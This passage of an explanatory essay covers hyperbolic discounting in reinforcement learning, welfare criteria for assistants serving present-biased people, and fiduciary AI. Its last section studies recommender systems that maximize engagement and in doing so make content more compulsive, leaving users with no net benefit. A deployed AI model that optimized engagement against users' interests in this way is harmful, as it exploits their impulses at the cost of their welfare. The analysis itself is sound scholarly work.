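The part in parentheses is what the rest of the series will be worth one step later. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the series is worth r₀ + r₁/2 + r₂/3. One step later, the rest is worth r₁ + r₂/2, and no single multiplier turns that into r₁/2 + r₂/3. In the gym example, exercising is worth −1 to someone who has just joined, so a Bellman calculation would record going home as the best way to continue, even though the same exercise was worth +2 before they joined.

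Hyperbolic discounting also weakens the guarantee that learning will converge. With exponential discounting, each update multiplies any error in the estimate of V(s′) by γ, so the errors shrink toward zero over repeated updates. With a hyperbola where k = 1, as Moghimi and colleagues point out, the multiplier is 1/2 for the first step of delay but 10/11 for the tenth, and it keeps approaching 1, so errors about the distant future hardly shrink. The total value can also be infinite, since a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Schultheis and colleagues prove that raising the hyperbola to any power above 1 makes the total finite as long as rewards are bounded.

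Even when the total is finite, there is no longer one best policy. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) describes "a plethora of temporary optimal policies," where each is best from one date but not from later ones. A programmer who gives up exponential discounting must therefore decide how the agent should treat its earlier plans.

### Discounting that changes with age

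Strotz's proof that only exponential discounting is consistent assumes that a person weighs delays in the same way at every age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, drop this assumption. An agent of age k gives a reward at date t the weight d(k, t), and these weights may change with age. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a number c such that

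d(k, t) = c × d(1, t) for every date t from k onward.

Growing older may multiply all the remaining weights by the same number, but it may not change their ratios.

For example, an agent might at first give rewards on one date twice the weight of rewards on a later date, but three times the weight when the agent is older. Offered 1 unit on the earlier date or 2.5 units on the later one, it at first plans to wait, because 2.5 is more than 2. When it is older, it takes the 1 unit, because 3 is more than 2.5. Its choice would not have changed if the ratio of the weights had stayed the same.

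People may become more patient as they age. Under this condition, that change is consistent only if, at 20, they already give the years after 60 the same relative weights that they will give them at 60.

An agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed date, and none after it, is time-consistent, but an agent that always counts only the current step and the next one is not. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the second agent can take a prize once, and the prize is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. Taking it at the next step always looks better than taking it now, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of moving horizon, although Lattimore and Hutter think few games have rewards that would cause this problem.

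Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in γ, do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss, judged by its initial discount weights, is at most roughly the sum of all the changes in its weights over time. But that sum can grow large over many steps, which is how a slight present bias could delay a worsening chore for 20 weeks.

The condition also allows hyperbolic discounting if the agent always counts delay from its first step, as Schultheis and colleagues assume.

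### Agents that discount hyperbolically

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* avoids the Bellman problem by having an agent learn a separate value for each of many discount factors γ, using ordinary exponential updates, then take a weighted sum of those values. The resulting discounting is roughly hyperbolic because, as in Sozou's account of unknown risks, averaging exponential curves can produce a hyperbola. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) had already used a similar idea to model animal learning in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*.

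The first test was a single choice between paths, in which path number i takes i² steps and pays i units at the end. In each run, the agent faced a constant risk of dying at each step. It didn't know this risk, which was drawn from the distribution that makes hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05 correct. With this distribution, a path of 100 steps that pays 10 units is worth 1.67, but an agent with γ = 0.975, which is tuned to choose the best path, would value it at 0.80. The average squared error across the paths was 0.002 for the hyperbolic agent and at least 0.57 for agents with a single γ. When the risk came from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent's error was only slightly lower than that of the agent with γ = 0.975 (0.235 against 0.266).

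The researchers then added the method to Rainbow, a strong Atari-playing agent, and improved its results in 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned values for many γs and acted on only one of them did nearly as well, so choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting seems to have added little. Most of the gain seems to come from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, which gives the network a better description of each situation.

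This agent measures delay from the present at every step, so with k = 0.2 it would reverse its choice between $100 and $110, as a present-biased person would. Its predictions about its own later choices are less like a person's. Ordinary updates compute the value for each γ as if the agent would choose all its later actions using that γ alone, which is neither naive nor sophisticated planning.

Moghimi and colleagues treat the resetting as a flaw. They built an agent that also receives the number of steps since the start and keeps the weights it had at step zero. In practice, the mix of γs shifts over time. If an agent starts with equal weight on γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, then after five steps 95% of the weight is on 0.9. This agent would wait for the $110 as planned, so it is a resolute planner.

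Both kinds of agent trained on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game. The time-consistent agent did better than the resetting agent in 39 games, but part of its advantage came from receiving the step count as an input. When the resetting agent also received the step count, the time-consistent agent did better in 33 games, with a mean gain of 15.73% and a median gain of 8.02%.

This may not show that consistency itself helps. With k = 0.05, one more step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 4.8% at the start but by only 0.8% after 100 steps. The time-consistent agent therefore becomes more patient during a game, while the resetting agent always discounts the next step by 4.8%. Points count the same whenever the agent scores them, so some of the advantage could come from planning further ahead. The time-consistent agent also beat, in 36 games, an agent that acted only on the largest γ,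 but that agent didn't receive the step count.

Moghimi and colleagues write that their method captures preference reversals, by which they mean that an agent may take $1 today over $1.10 tomorrow but choose the $1.10 when the same offer comes a year later. Such an agent grows more patient over time, as in Sozou's model, and never abandons a plan. In their investment example, a simulated investor can pay for a goal worth 1,000 units of utility after 15 periods or save for one worth 2,000 after 30. The investor buys the earlier goal in 44% of runs under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05 and in 28% under exponential discounting with γ = 0.99. This difference shows more impatience, which exponential discounting can also produce. The hyperbolic function gives the later date 70% of the weight of the earlier one, and so does an exponential function with γ of about 0.976.

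### Algorithms that look for an equilibrium

An agent could also plan like a sophisticated person, by finding a solution, or equilibrium, to the game between its present and later selves. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium always exists in their setting, but there may be more than one, as with the worsening chore that has no deadline. They see this ambiguity as another reason to give agents consistent discounting.

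Recent algorithms are designed to find such an equilibrium. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (Guo, Huang and Yu, 2026) presents one that doesn't need a model of its environment. The algorithm holds its predictions about later outcomes fixed, which leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and improves the policy. It then updates the predictions to match the new policy, and repeats. In two investment problems, the results came close to the theoretical solutions, but the learned policies varied notably more from run to run with non-exponential than with exponential discounting.

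Repeating these two steps doesn't always lead to an answer. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) proves that a related method converges quickly if the agent discounts the future strongly enough. The paper also gives an example with weak discounting and only two states, in which the method alternates forever between two policies even though there is just one equilibrium.

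A preference learner could use these algorithms to predict what a sophisticated person will do in settings more complicated than Beth's walk to lunch. There is less reason to use them to plan on that person's behalf, because an assistant that discounted this way would add a conflict between its own present and future selves to the one the person already has.

### Several timescales in the brain

Neuroscientists also use reinforcement learning as a model of the brain. Dopamine neurons seem to signal how much better or worse things are going than expected, which is the error that Bellman-type algorithms use to correct their estimates. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that dopamine neurons respond to stimulation of this circuit much as the formula predicts, with a γ below 1.

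But the brain doesn't seem to have a single discount factor γ. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained eight mice to associate four odors with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They recorded 50 dopamine neurons and found that some neurons' responses to the odors fell steeply as the delay grew, while others' fell slowly. Exponential curves fitted individual neurons better than hyperbolic ones. A neuron's discount factor in this task was correlated with its discount factor in a second task, so the differences between neurons are unlikely to be just noise.

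*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that, in rats, the time horizons of dopamine signals differ between parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons* gives examples of two monkey neurons, one best described by a γ of 0.66 and the other by a γ of 0, meaning that it responds only to immediate reward.

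Several timescales let an animal distinguish the size of a reward from its timing. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 units in five steps has the same value as an immediate reward of 5.9 units, so this value alone can't distinguish them. With γ = 0.5, the delayed reward is worth 0.3 and the immediate one is still worth 5.9. In simulations by Masset and colleagues, a network that received values for three different γs could estimate when a reward would come, regardless of its size. It could also estimate the reward's hyperbolic value, which a network with a single γ couldn't do reliably.

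Masset and colleagues suggest that differences in discount rate between neurons could explain why people and animals don't discount exponentially. If the brain averages the neurons' values, its choices could look hyperbolic even though each neuron discounts exponentially. But the same values could also be combined into an exponential curve or many others, so the recordings don't show which curve guides choice. The mice in the odor task didn't choose between a sooner and a later reward, and the longest delay was under 10 seconds, much shorter than the delays in decisions about diets or deadlines. The results also don't show whether the brain measures delay anew from the moment of each choice, which it must do for hyperbolic discounting to lead to broken plans.

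Even a perfectly consistent animal could use neurons with both short and longer timescales to keep track of when rewards will arrive. It would therefore also be a mistake to identify the short-timescale neurons with the acting self and the others with the long-run self.

### Three sets of weights on the future

A preference learner that uses reinforcement learning can involve three sets of weights on future outcomes. The person's discount function D(t) describes how they choose, so the learner needs it to predict their behavior and infer their utilities. Welfare weights specify how much each later outcome counts toward what is good for the person. The learner's own discount factor γ is part of its planning method.

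Suppose the smart pantry plans in one-hour steps, using the fact that a bag of Doritos gives the owner 6 units of pleasure at once and 10 units of harm ten hours later. The owner has β = 0.5 and does not otherwise discount the future. The table shows the bag's value under different weights.

| Weights | Value of eating the bag |
|---|---|
| The owner's at the moment of choice (β = 0.5) | 6 − 5 = +1 |
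| The long-run self's (β = 1) | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| The pantry's, with γ = 0.99 per hour | 6 − 9.0 = −3.0 |
| The pantry's, with γ = 0.9 per hour | 6 − 3.5 = +2.5 |

The pantry must use β = 0.5 to predict that the owner will eat any bag in the house. With β = 1, it would predict that the owner would leave the bag alone, and would calculate no harm from keeping one for guests. If it used β = 0.5 to judge the outcome, it would buy the bag as a treat. It would also buy the bag if γ were below about 0.95, even if it had inferred the owner's utilities and β perfectly. An engineer could cause this by lowering γ to make training more stable, without considering the owner's health.

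An engineer can also make the opposite mistake of treating a convenient γ as the person's own discount function, which leads the learner to infer the wrong utilities. Giving the pantry's planner a hyperbolic discount function wouldn't fix this, because the planner's discount weights are not a model of the owner.

One remedy is to count the whole harm in the hour when the owner eats the bag. The reward for that hour is then −4, and γ reduces the pleasure and the harm by the same proportion. γ still affects how the pantry compares this week's snacks with next month's, so it should stay close to 1 over any period that matters to the owner. But an engineer who sets the reward at −4 has already decided to use the long-run self's judgment, and no choice of γ can justify that decision.

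## Which self a learner should serve

The choice between selves matters only when they disagree. Suppose a task takes 6 units of effort today and brings 8 units of benefit tomorrow, for a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. The day before, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the task is worth 0.5 × (8 − 6) = +1 and the person plans to do it. On the day, it is worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2, so they don't do it. To the long-run self, it is worth 8 − 6 = +2. An assistant that manages this person's calendar could not determine from these numbers alone whether to hold them to the plan.

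To decide which self to serve, a learner needs a welfare criterion, a rule for judging which outcome is better for a person whose selves disagree. The table applies five criteria to the task and to a treat that gives 3 units of pleasure today and 4 units of discomfort tomorrow.

| Whose judgment counts | Task (−6 today, +8 tomorrow) | Treat (+3 today, −4 tomorrow) |
|---|---|---|
| The planner, a day earlier | +1 | −0.5 |
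| The acting self | −2 | +1 |
| The long-run self | +2 | −1 |
| The next day's self, who gives yesterday half weight | +5 | −2.5 |
| All of them (Pareto improvement) | No answer | No answer for a single treat |

### The long-run self and the planner

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) admit in *Present Bias* that economists have no agreed criterion for which self's preferences should count, but they recommend using the long-run self's. One argument for this is that present bias gives extra weight to whichever day is the present. Only a person's Tuesday self gives that weight to Tuesday's effort, and only their Wednesday self gives it to Wednesday's. Setting the present-bias parameter β to 1 therefore removes only the part of each self's judgment that the others don't share.

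Nobody has the long-run self's preferences at the moment of choosing. Suppose that ensuring the task gets done tomorrow takes 1.5 units of effort today. The long-run self favors this, since −1.5 + 2 = +0.5. But today's planner opposes it, since −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, and tomorrow's acting self doesn't want to do the task at all. An assistant that served the long-run self would impose an arrangement that the person rejects on both days.

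The planner, by contrast, is a real person who says on Monday what they want to do on Tuesday, so an assistant that holds them to the plan can quote their own words. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, call favoring the earlier self in this way the priority rule, and point out that behavioral economists would accept it only if the earlier self were the farsighted one. If someone planned on Monday to get drunk on Tuesday, but on Tuesday wanted to stay sober, few people would hold them to the plan.

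It is also unclear which earlier self a learner should serve, since last night's plan may differ from last year's. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) collects several objections to favoring an earlier self. Gul and Pesendorfer object that a policymaker who follows the first self's preferences is "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves." Ariel Rubinstein asks why the first self's utility should be the basis for judging welfare.

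### The acting self and the self who looks back

The acting self does the work or eats the food, and knows things the planner couldn't have known, such as that they have twisted an ankle. Mitrouchev and Buonomo link the rule of following this self to consumer sovereignty, the liberal principle that people are the best judges of their own well-being. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a weaker version, arguing for humility and a working presumption in favor of respecting people's choices. The presumption can be overridden, for example when a choice leads to serious illness and the person gets too little in return.

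The problem with serving the acting self is that tomorrow's acting self will have different priorities. In *The Social Discount Rate*, Caplin and Leahy (2000) argue that these later selves deserve some weight too. Economists usually judge a stream of consumption by the preferences a person has at the start, which Caplin and Leahy call the "dictatorship of the present."

The argument also applies to exponential discounters, who never change their plans. Someone who gives next year less weight than this year will still agree with that ranking a year later only if they then give the past more weight than the present. A thirty-year-old would have to care more about an apple eaten at age three than about one to eat today. Most people care more about the present than the past, and would rather have finished an unpleasant job last week than do it tonight. They can therefore carry out a plan exactly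 and later wish they had saved more.

The later self knows how things turned out but may underweight the effort, because it is over and the benefit has just arrived. Suppose a task takes 6 units of effort and brings only 5 units of benefit. The planner, the acting self and the long-run self all think it isn't worth doing, but a later self who gives yesterday's effort half weight values the task at 5 − 3 = +2. An assistant that served the later self would schedule too much of this kind of work, and training an assistant on hindsight ratings could have the same effect.

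Regret is weak evidence of a mistake. Caplin and Leahy cite a study in which people looking back on their lives most regretted not spending more time on education. They might feel that way even if they had studied exactly the right amount, since they now enjoy the benefits and no longer have to do the homework. Mitrouchev and Buonomo quote Sunstein's point that an experience someone regrets may still have been one of the best of their life.

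### What every self can agree on

A learner can avoid choosing between a person's selves by treating them as separate people and looking for Pareto improvements, which are changes that make at least one self better off and none worse off. But this test often doesn't settle which option is better, because doing an unpleasant task or giving up a single treat makes the acting self worse off.

The selves can still agree about a habit. Suppose the treat is available on four days in a row. Eating it is worth 3 − 2 = +1 to the acting self each day, whatever they do on the other days, so they eat it every day. Seen from the first day, this brings 3 units of pleasure at once. On each of the next three days, a new treat gives 3 units and the previous one takes away 4, for a net −1. The fifth day brings only the last 4 units of discomfort. The total is

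3 + 0.5 × (−1 − 1 − 1 − 4) = −0.5.

Abstaining throughout is worth 0, so the first-day self would prefer it. If the later selves ignore the past, they value the four treats at −4 on day two, −3.5 on day three, −3 on day four and −4 on day five, so they prefer abstaining too. They would still prefer it if they gave past days full weight. Following the acting self each day therefore leaves all these selves worse off.

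The number of days matters because each self enjoys one treat at full weight but also counts the harm from the others, which grows with each extra day. If the treat were available on only two days, the self on the first day would value having both treats at +0.5 and would object to abstaining. With three days, that self would be indifferent.

Caliendo and Findley prove a similar result for people who foresee their own behavior. In their example, a tree bears one new fruit each period, which tastes twice as good if left to ripen for another period. Someone with β = 0.4 always eats it unripe. If there are at least three periods in which to eat fruit, every self would be better off with a commitment to wait for ripe fruit. If ripe fruit tastes only a third better, at least six periods are needed. When the problem is to make a cake last, the minimum is between four and nine periods for β from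 0.2 to 0.8, regardless of how much people discount the past. O'Donoghue and Rabin also note that the long-run and Pareto criteria often lead to the same conclusion.

But this agreement is fragile. The first day's self most prefers to eat the treat that day and abstain afterward, which is worth +1 to it. Each later self feels the same way about its own day's treat. If someone asks for an exception "just this once," a Pareto comparison with abstaining doesn't settle whether the assistant should agree. Such a comparison also lets one self block a change that a hundred others want.

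Compensation can sometimes make a policy acceptable to a self who would otherwise lose from it. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla argue in *Time Inconsistency and Welfare* that cigarette taxes alone aren't a Pareto improvement, because they benefit today's smoker at the expense of future selves who have less demand for self-control. They suggest that people who start smoking could buy a license that commits their future selves to taxes with compensation.

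An assistant could also change when a benefit arrives. If 5 of the task's 8 units of benefit came today, the acting self would value the task at −6 + 5 + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5. All the selves in the table would then favor doing the task, and the assistant wouldn't have to choose between them.

### Whether distance gives a truer view

The case for the planner or the long-run self usually assumes that people judge better from a distance. The economist Douglas Bernheim objects that the quasi-hyperbolic formula fits people's choices equally well if they judge the present correctly and think too coldly about the future. He also suspects that some economists favor the long-run self because they are successful workaholics who expect others to share their values.

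Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a way to judge welfare without assuming that either view is correct. An analyst starts with all of a person's choices and excludes only those based on a misunderstanding of the options or their consequences. One outcome then counts as better than another if, in the remaining choices, the person never picks the second when the first is available.

If neither the planner nor the acting self misunderstands anything, both selves' preferences count. With β = 0.5, the planner would do a task that takes 6 units of effort if it brought more than 6 units of benefit, while the acting self would want more than 12. The task is worth doing if it brings more than 12, not worth doing if it brings less than 6, and ambiguous in between. With β = 0.9, which is closer to the average estimate for effort, the ambiguous range is only 6 to 6.67. For many people, the choice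 between these two selves therefore affects only close calls, although small losses can add up when the same choice recurs every day.

Sometimes there is evidence that one self misunderstands. Bernheim and Rangel argued in 2004 that addictive drugs disrupt a brain mechanism that forecasts rewards, so that cues associated with the drug make it seem more rewarding than it will be. That is a good reason to exclude choices made in the presence of such cues, but it isn't evidence that someone who puts off their taxes has misunderstood anything.

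Planners can also be wrong, because it is hard to imagine a feeling in advance. But this is a reason to side with the acting self only if planners underrate the effort more than the benefit. If they underrate both by half, a task that seemed to take 6 units of effort and bring 8 units of benefit actually takes 12 and brings 16, so it is still worth doing. But someone who books a run for 6 a.m. may know the health benefits from a leaflet and forget how cold it will be. If the run takes 9 units of effort instead of 6 and still brings 8 units of benefit, it is worth −1 even to the long-run self. The assistant should then correct its estimate of the effort, perhaps by asking how the last few runs felt, and keep β at 1 when judging whether the next one is worthwhile.

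Immediate feelings are also part of a person's life, whoever is judging it. If resisting temptation is unpleasant, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a long-run calculation has to include that unpleasantness.

The long-run self doesn't treat all of a person's life equally either, because setting β to 1 leaves δ unchanged. With δ = 0.95 per year, an event in 30 years has 21% of the weight of the same event today. Caplin and Leahy show that a little concern for later selves is enough to remove this discount. If each later year's self gets a twentieth of the weight of today's self and doesn't care about the past, pleasures in all years count equally.

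### Future selves and endorsed desires

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave another reason to take later selves seriously. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in survival is psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, which can weaken over time. Someone may therefore have less self-interested reason to care about their distant future, but harming that future self becomes more like harming another person. Parfit's example is a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later.

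On this view, an assistant that buys the boy's cigarettes can't fully defend itself by saying it was his choice. But Parfit's argument gives little support to present bias. A person has nearly as many connections with tomorrow's self as with today's, and those connections, such as memories and intentions, fade gradually. A β of 0.5 instead halves the weight of everything after today and adds no further discount over time.

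Mitrouchev and Buonomo think economists should settle what makes someone the same person over time before deciding which of that person's preferences has authority. They find that philosophers don't agree on an answer. This disagreement is a serious problem for choices about old age, but much less so for choices about tonight's snack, because hardly any plausible theory would treat the person who eats the Doritos and the person who later has the stomachache as different people.

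Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires by level instead of by when a person has them. A first-order desire is for something, such as a cigarette, while a second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, uses this distinction to explain authenticity online. On this account, people are more fully themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection.

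People often endorse their long-run self's plans, but not always. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to paint. She may go to work every day as planned, without any present bias, and still not endorse the plan. An assistant that helped her bill more hours would serve her long-run self without helping her become the person she wants to be.

Clicks and viewing times are weak evidence of second-order desires. Brown points out that if a video plays for twelve seconds, the user may have enjoyed it, or it may have caught their eye even though they consider such videos a waste of time. They may also have watched because they hated it, or not have watched at all because their spouse was talking to them. Brown suggests that recommender systems ask people about these desires directly, through surveys or conversation, or let them choose between feeds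 run by different organizations.

Existing controls have had limited success because many people don't bother to use them. People may also form a preference only when someone asks about it. And a system that shows only what people have already endorsed may keep them from discovering something about themselves. Brown discusses a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending shows and music with lesbian or bisexual themes, which she might never have asked for.

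A second-order desire is still a desire, and reflection doesn't always improve it. Someone may wish they didn't enjoy romance novels only because their friends look down on the genre. An assistant that removed the novels would be enforcing the friends' tastes. Asking why the person wants to change, and whether they would still want to if nobody knew what they read, may help distinguish shame from a wish of their own.

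### Acting without an answer

An assistant has to act even if nobody can say which criterion is right. *Normative Economics and Paternalism* describes paternalism as weighing a person's selves against one another. An assistant that follows every click still does this weighing, because it gives all the weight to the self acting at that moment.

There are practical reasons to be cautious, though. *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) points out that people differ in whether they have a bias and how strong it is, and that outside help may weaken their self-control, much as the smart pantry displaced its owner's habit of buying small bags.

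The simplest policy is for the assistant to ask on Monday whether it should hold the person to Tuesday's task. A time-consistent person loses only a few seconds by answering. As in the earlier exercise example, the answer can show what the long-run self prefers even if the assistant doesn't know β. It can't show whether the planner should be in charge, because an answer given on Monday is only the planner's opinion.

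The assistant could also ask again afterward and pay particular attention to answers that go against the later self's usual bias. If a task took 6 units of effort, a later self who gives yesterday half weight will regret doing it only if it brought less than 3 units of benefit. The long-run self would certainly agree that it wasn't worth doing. Similarly, if someone is still glad about last night's treat when only the discomfort is left, that is a good reason for the pantry to buy it again.

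A learner could also offer a commitment that the person can revoke with a day's notice, like the website blocker mentioned earlier. This gives the planner some protection without binding the person to a plan they no longer want on reflection. However, naive people may decline the offer, and there is still a trade-off between commitment and flexibility.

If the assistant gives each self some weight, its decision can depend on how the selves' values are scaled. Suppose it gives the long-run self 60% of the weight and the acting self 40%. The task is then worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4, so the assistant encourages it. If the planner gets the 60% instead, the task is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the assistant doesn't. The planner and the long-run self rank these options the same way, and the answer changes only because the planner gives the whole task half weight. No choice the person makes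 could show which scale is right for comparing selves.

A mixture can also keep the inconsistency it was meant to resolve. Giving the long-run self 60% of the weight and the acting self 40% is the same as valuing the task with β = 0.8. If the assistant repeats this calculation each day with that day's acting self, it will be present-biased too, though less so than its user. Counting votes instead of adding utilities doesn't help much. Mitrouchev and Buonomo note that a majority of a person's selves might be shortsighted, and there is no obvious reason to give them all an equal vote.

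The safest policy may be to make only changes that help people with present bias and do little harm to people with consistent preferences, an approach that Colin Camerer and colleagues called asymmetric paternalism in 2003. A small obstacle is one example, but it deters only people who are nearly indifferent. Suppose a treat gives 3 units of pleasure now and 4 units of harm later, and reaching it on a high shelf takes 0.3 units of effort. Someone who weights the later harm by β = 0.7 values the treat at 3 − 2.8 = 0.2, so they will leave it there. Someone with β = 0.5 values it at 3 − 2 = 1, so they will fetch it anyway and be 0.3 units worse off than if it had been within reach.

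A delay can work better. If the pantry takes orders for treats only a day ahead, both the pleasure and the discomfort are in the future when the owner decides. A person with any β who understands the consequences will then decline a treat worth 3 − 4 = −1 in the long run. A consistent person who would suffer only 1 unit of discomfort will order it and get it a day later. The delay mainly hurts people with an unexpected guest and those whose acting self was right. Letting the owner skip the delay a few times a month would limit the loss to both groups.

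Caplin and Leahy would also rather change incentives than dictate choices, because planners often lack information or have aims of their own. They think it is often better to let people make their own mistakes than to impose society's mistakes on them.

### The assistant as a fiduciary

Legal concern about planners with their own aims is old. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward the person they serve. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) explain that these duties apply when the fiduciary has power over someone who can't spell out in a contract everything the fiduciary should do. Many users of AI systems are in this position. Few people read the terms they accept, and a system trained to maximize clicks can learn to present choices in a way that gets their uninformed consent.

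Benthall and Shekman propose that designers first establish whom the system serves and what is in those people's best interests, then make the system loyal to those interests. For AI assistants, they list duties suggested by other researchers, such as having no conflicts of interest, making the system's objective transparent and asking users for enough input. A fiduciary assistant therefore couldn't treat a click as proof of what its user wants. But designers would still have to decide what a person's best interests are when that person's selves disagree.

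Trustees can face a similar conflict. A trustee may have to look after both a widow who lives on the income from an estate and the children who will inherit what is left. Spending more on the widow now leaves less for the children, much as a treat helps the acting self and hurts the later ones. As Benthall and Shekman explain, the trustee's duty of impartiality doesn't require equal treatment, but favoritism and the trustee's own interests must not influence the balance.

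If the duty applied to a person's selves, an assistant's developer could choose among several reasonable criteria, but could not choose one because it is profitable. A company that earns money on every bag of Doritos and decides that its pantry should serve the acting self would have to show that it would decide the same way if it earned more from small bags.

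## How maximizing engagement can work against present-biased users

A company that earns more from large bags of Doritos has an obvious reason to serve the acting self. But a recommender system can end up doing so even if its operator wants only to help users. Kleinberg and colleagues show this in the paper that compares a platform to a party host refilling a bowl of chips. In their model, the platform aims only to improve its users' welfare but can observe only engagement, measured as the number of items a user views in a session. Real recommenders rely on similar signals, and *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that these disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions.

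### An impulsive and a reflective system

The model divides a user into two systems. Each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive system, and when it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to continue. It gets v units of utility from each item while the user is still interested, and the user stays interested after each item with probability q. Once the user loses interest, further items bring no utility. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth W.

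A session therefore has two parts. While their interest lasts, the user looks at 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive system carries them through another p/(1 − p) items on average, and they lose W on each. Their expected utility is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and the expected length of the session is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective system foresees this and opens the app only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile, so the user is sophisticated in the earlier sense. However, p doesn't correspond to any particular β, because the impulsive system can represent habit or inattention as well as present bias. The reflective system's utility is the measure of the user's welfare, as in the previous section's long-run criterion.

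Suppose v = 1.4, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The user stays interested for five items on average and gains 0.4 from each. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more compulsive or instead finds content that holds the user's interest for longer.

| Content | p | q | Session length | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2 |
| More compulsive | 1/2 | 0.8 | 6 | 1 |
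| More compulsive still | 2/3 | 0.8 | 7 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| More interesting still | 0 | 6/7 | 7 | 2.8 |

Average sessions grow from five items to seven in both cases, so a platform that sees only this average can't tell whether it is helping users. If the platform keeps making content more compulsive, engagement rises steadily until p passes 2/3, when the user quits and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can vary, the value of p that makes sessions longest always leaves the user with no net benefit.

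Looking at the whole distribution of session lengths wouldn't solve the problem, because p and q affect it in exactly the same way. Take two users with v = 3.5 and W = 1, the first with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8 and the second with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5. Their sessions average six items and follow the same distribution, but the first user gains 11.5 units from a session and the second gains 1.

### When engagement is a fair guide

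Compulsive content may also be more valuable to users, so it isn't always bad for them. Suppose that in the first example v rises linearly with p, from 1.4 at p = 0 to 1.8 at p = 1/2. The user's utility then rises from 2 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1/2, before falling to zero at a p of about 0.84, where sessions average more than ten items. Higher engagement therefore goes with higher utility only up to p = 1/2.

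Engagement can also be a misleading measure when users don't act on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may hold someone's interest for ten videos worth 1.1 each, for a net gain of 1, while a better series would hold it for five videos worth 1.4 each, for a net gain of 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can fail to be the best for the user only if it is more compulsive, or if it holds the user's interest longer but is worth less per item. If no content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility.

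A platform needs other evidence to find out which situation it is in. It could ask people how long they meant to stay. If they wanted to see five items and saw seven, p/(1 − p) is 2, so p is 2/3. It could also insert a break, which gives the reflective system a chance to decide. People who are still interested will carry on, so if many leave at the break, the content is probably compulsive. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more compulsive. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to decide how far to trust engagement.

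The number of users is another clue. If the original example had a second user with a slightly better use for their time (W = 1.1), that user would quit when p rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while the first would stay and view seven items instead of six. The average session among the remaining users would get longer, but the total number of items viewed would fall from 12 to 7.

This clue depends on users knowing what a visit will be like. A naive user who believes p is 1/2 when it is 0.8 expects to gain 1 unit but loses 2. They may keep coming back for nine-item sessions, and the platform would see no warning in its user numbers. The model also leaves out habits, which could make p rise with use.

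### Learning from return visits

Opening an app is often more deliberate than staying on it. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta therefore propose inferring utility from when people come back. They assume that compulsive content makes people more likely to return soon but that this effect fades quickly, while useful content keeps bringing people back over a longer period.

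In their model, a session that took place s days ago adds

a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)

to the rate at which the user visits now. Here a₁ is the average number of further visits that the session triggers through impulse, and a₂ is the number it triggers through utility. The two effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂, with b₁ the larger.

For example, suppose the rates are b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1, as in the paper's simulations, and time is measured in days. A compulsive session might have a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a useful one a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. Each triggers half a return visit on average. Immediately afterward, the compulsive session adds 1.7 visits a day to the user's rate and the useful one adds 0.8. A day later, the compulsive session adds 0.07 and the useful one 0.15. A platform that counted return visits without regard to timing would value the two sessions equally.

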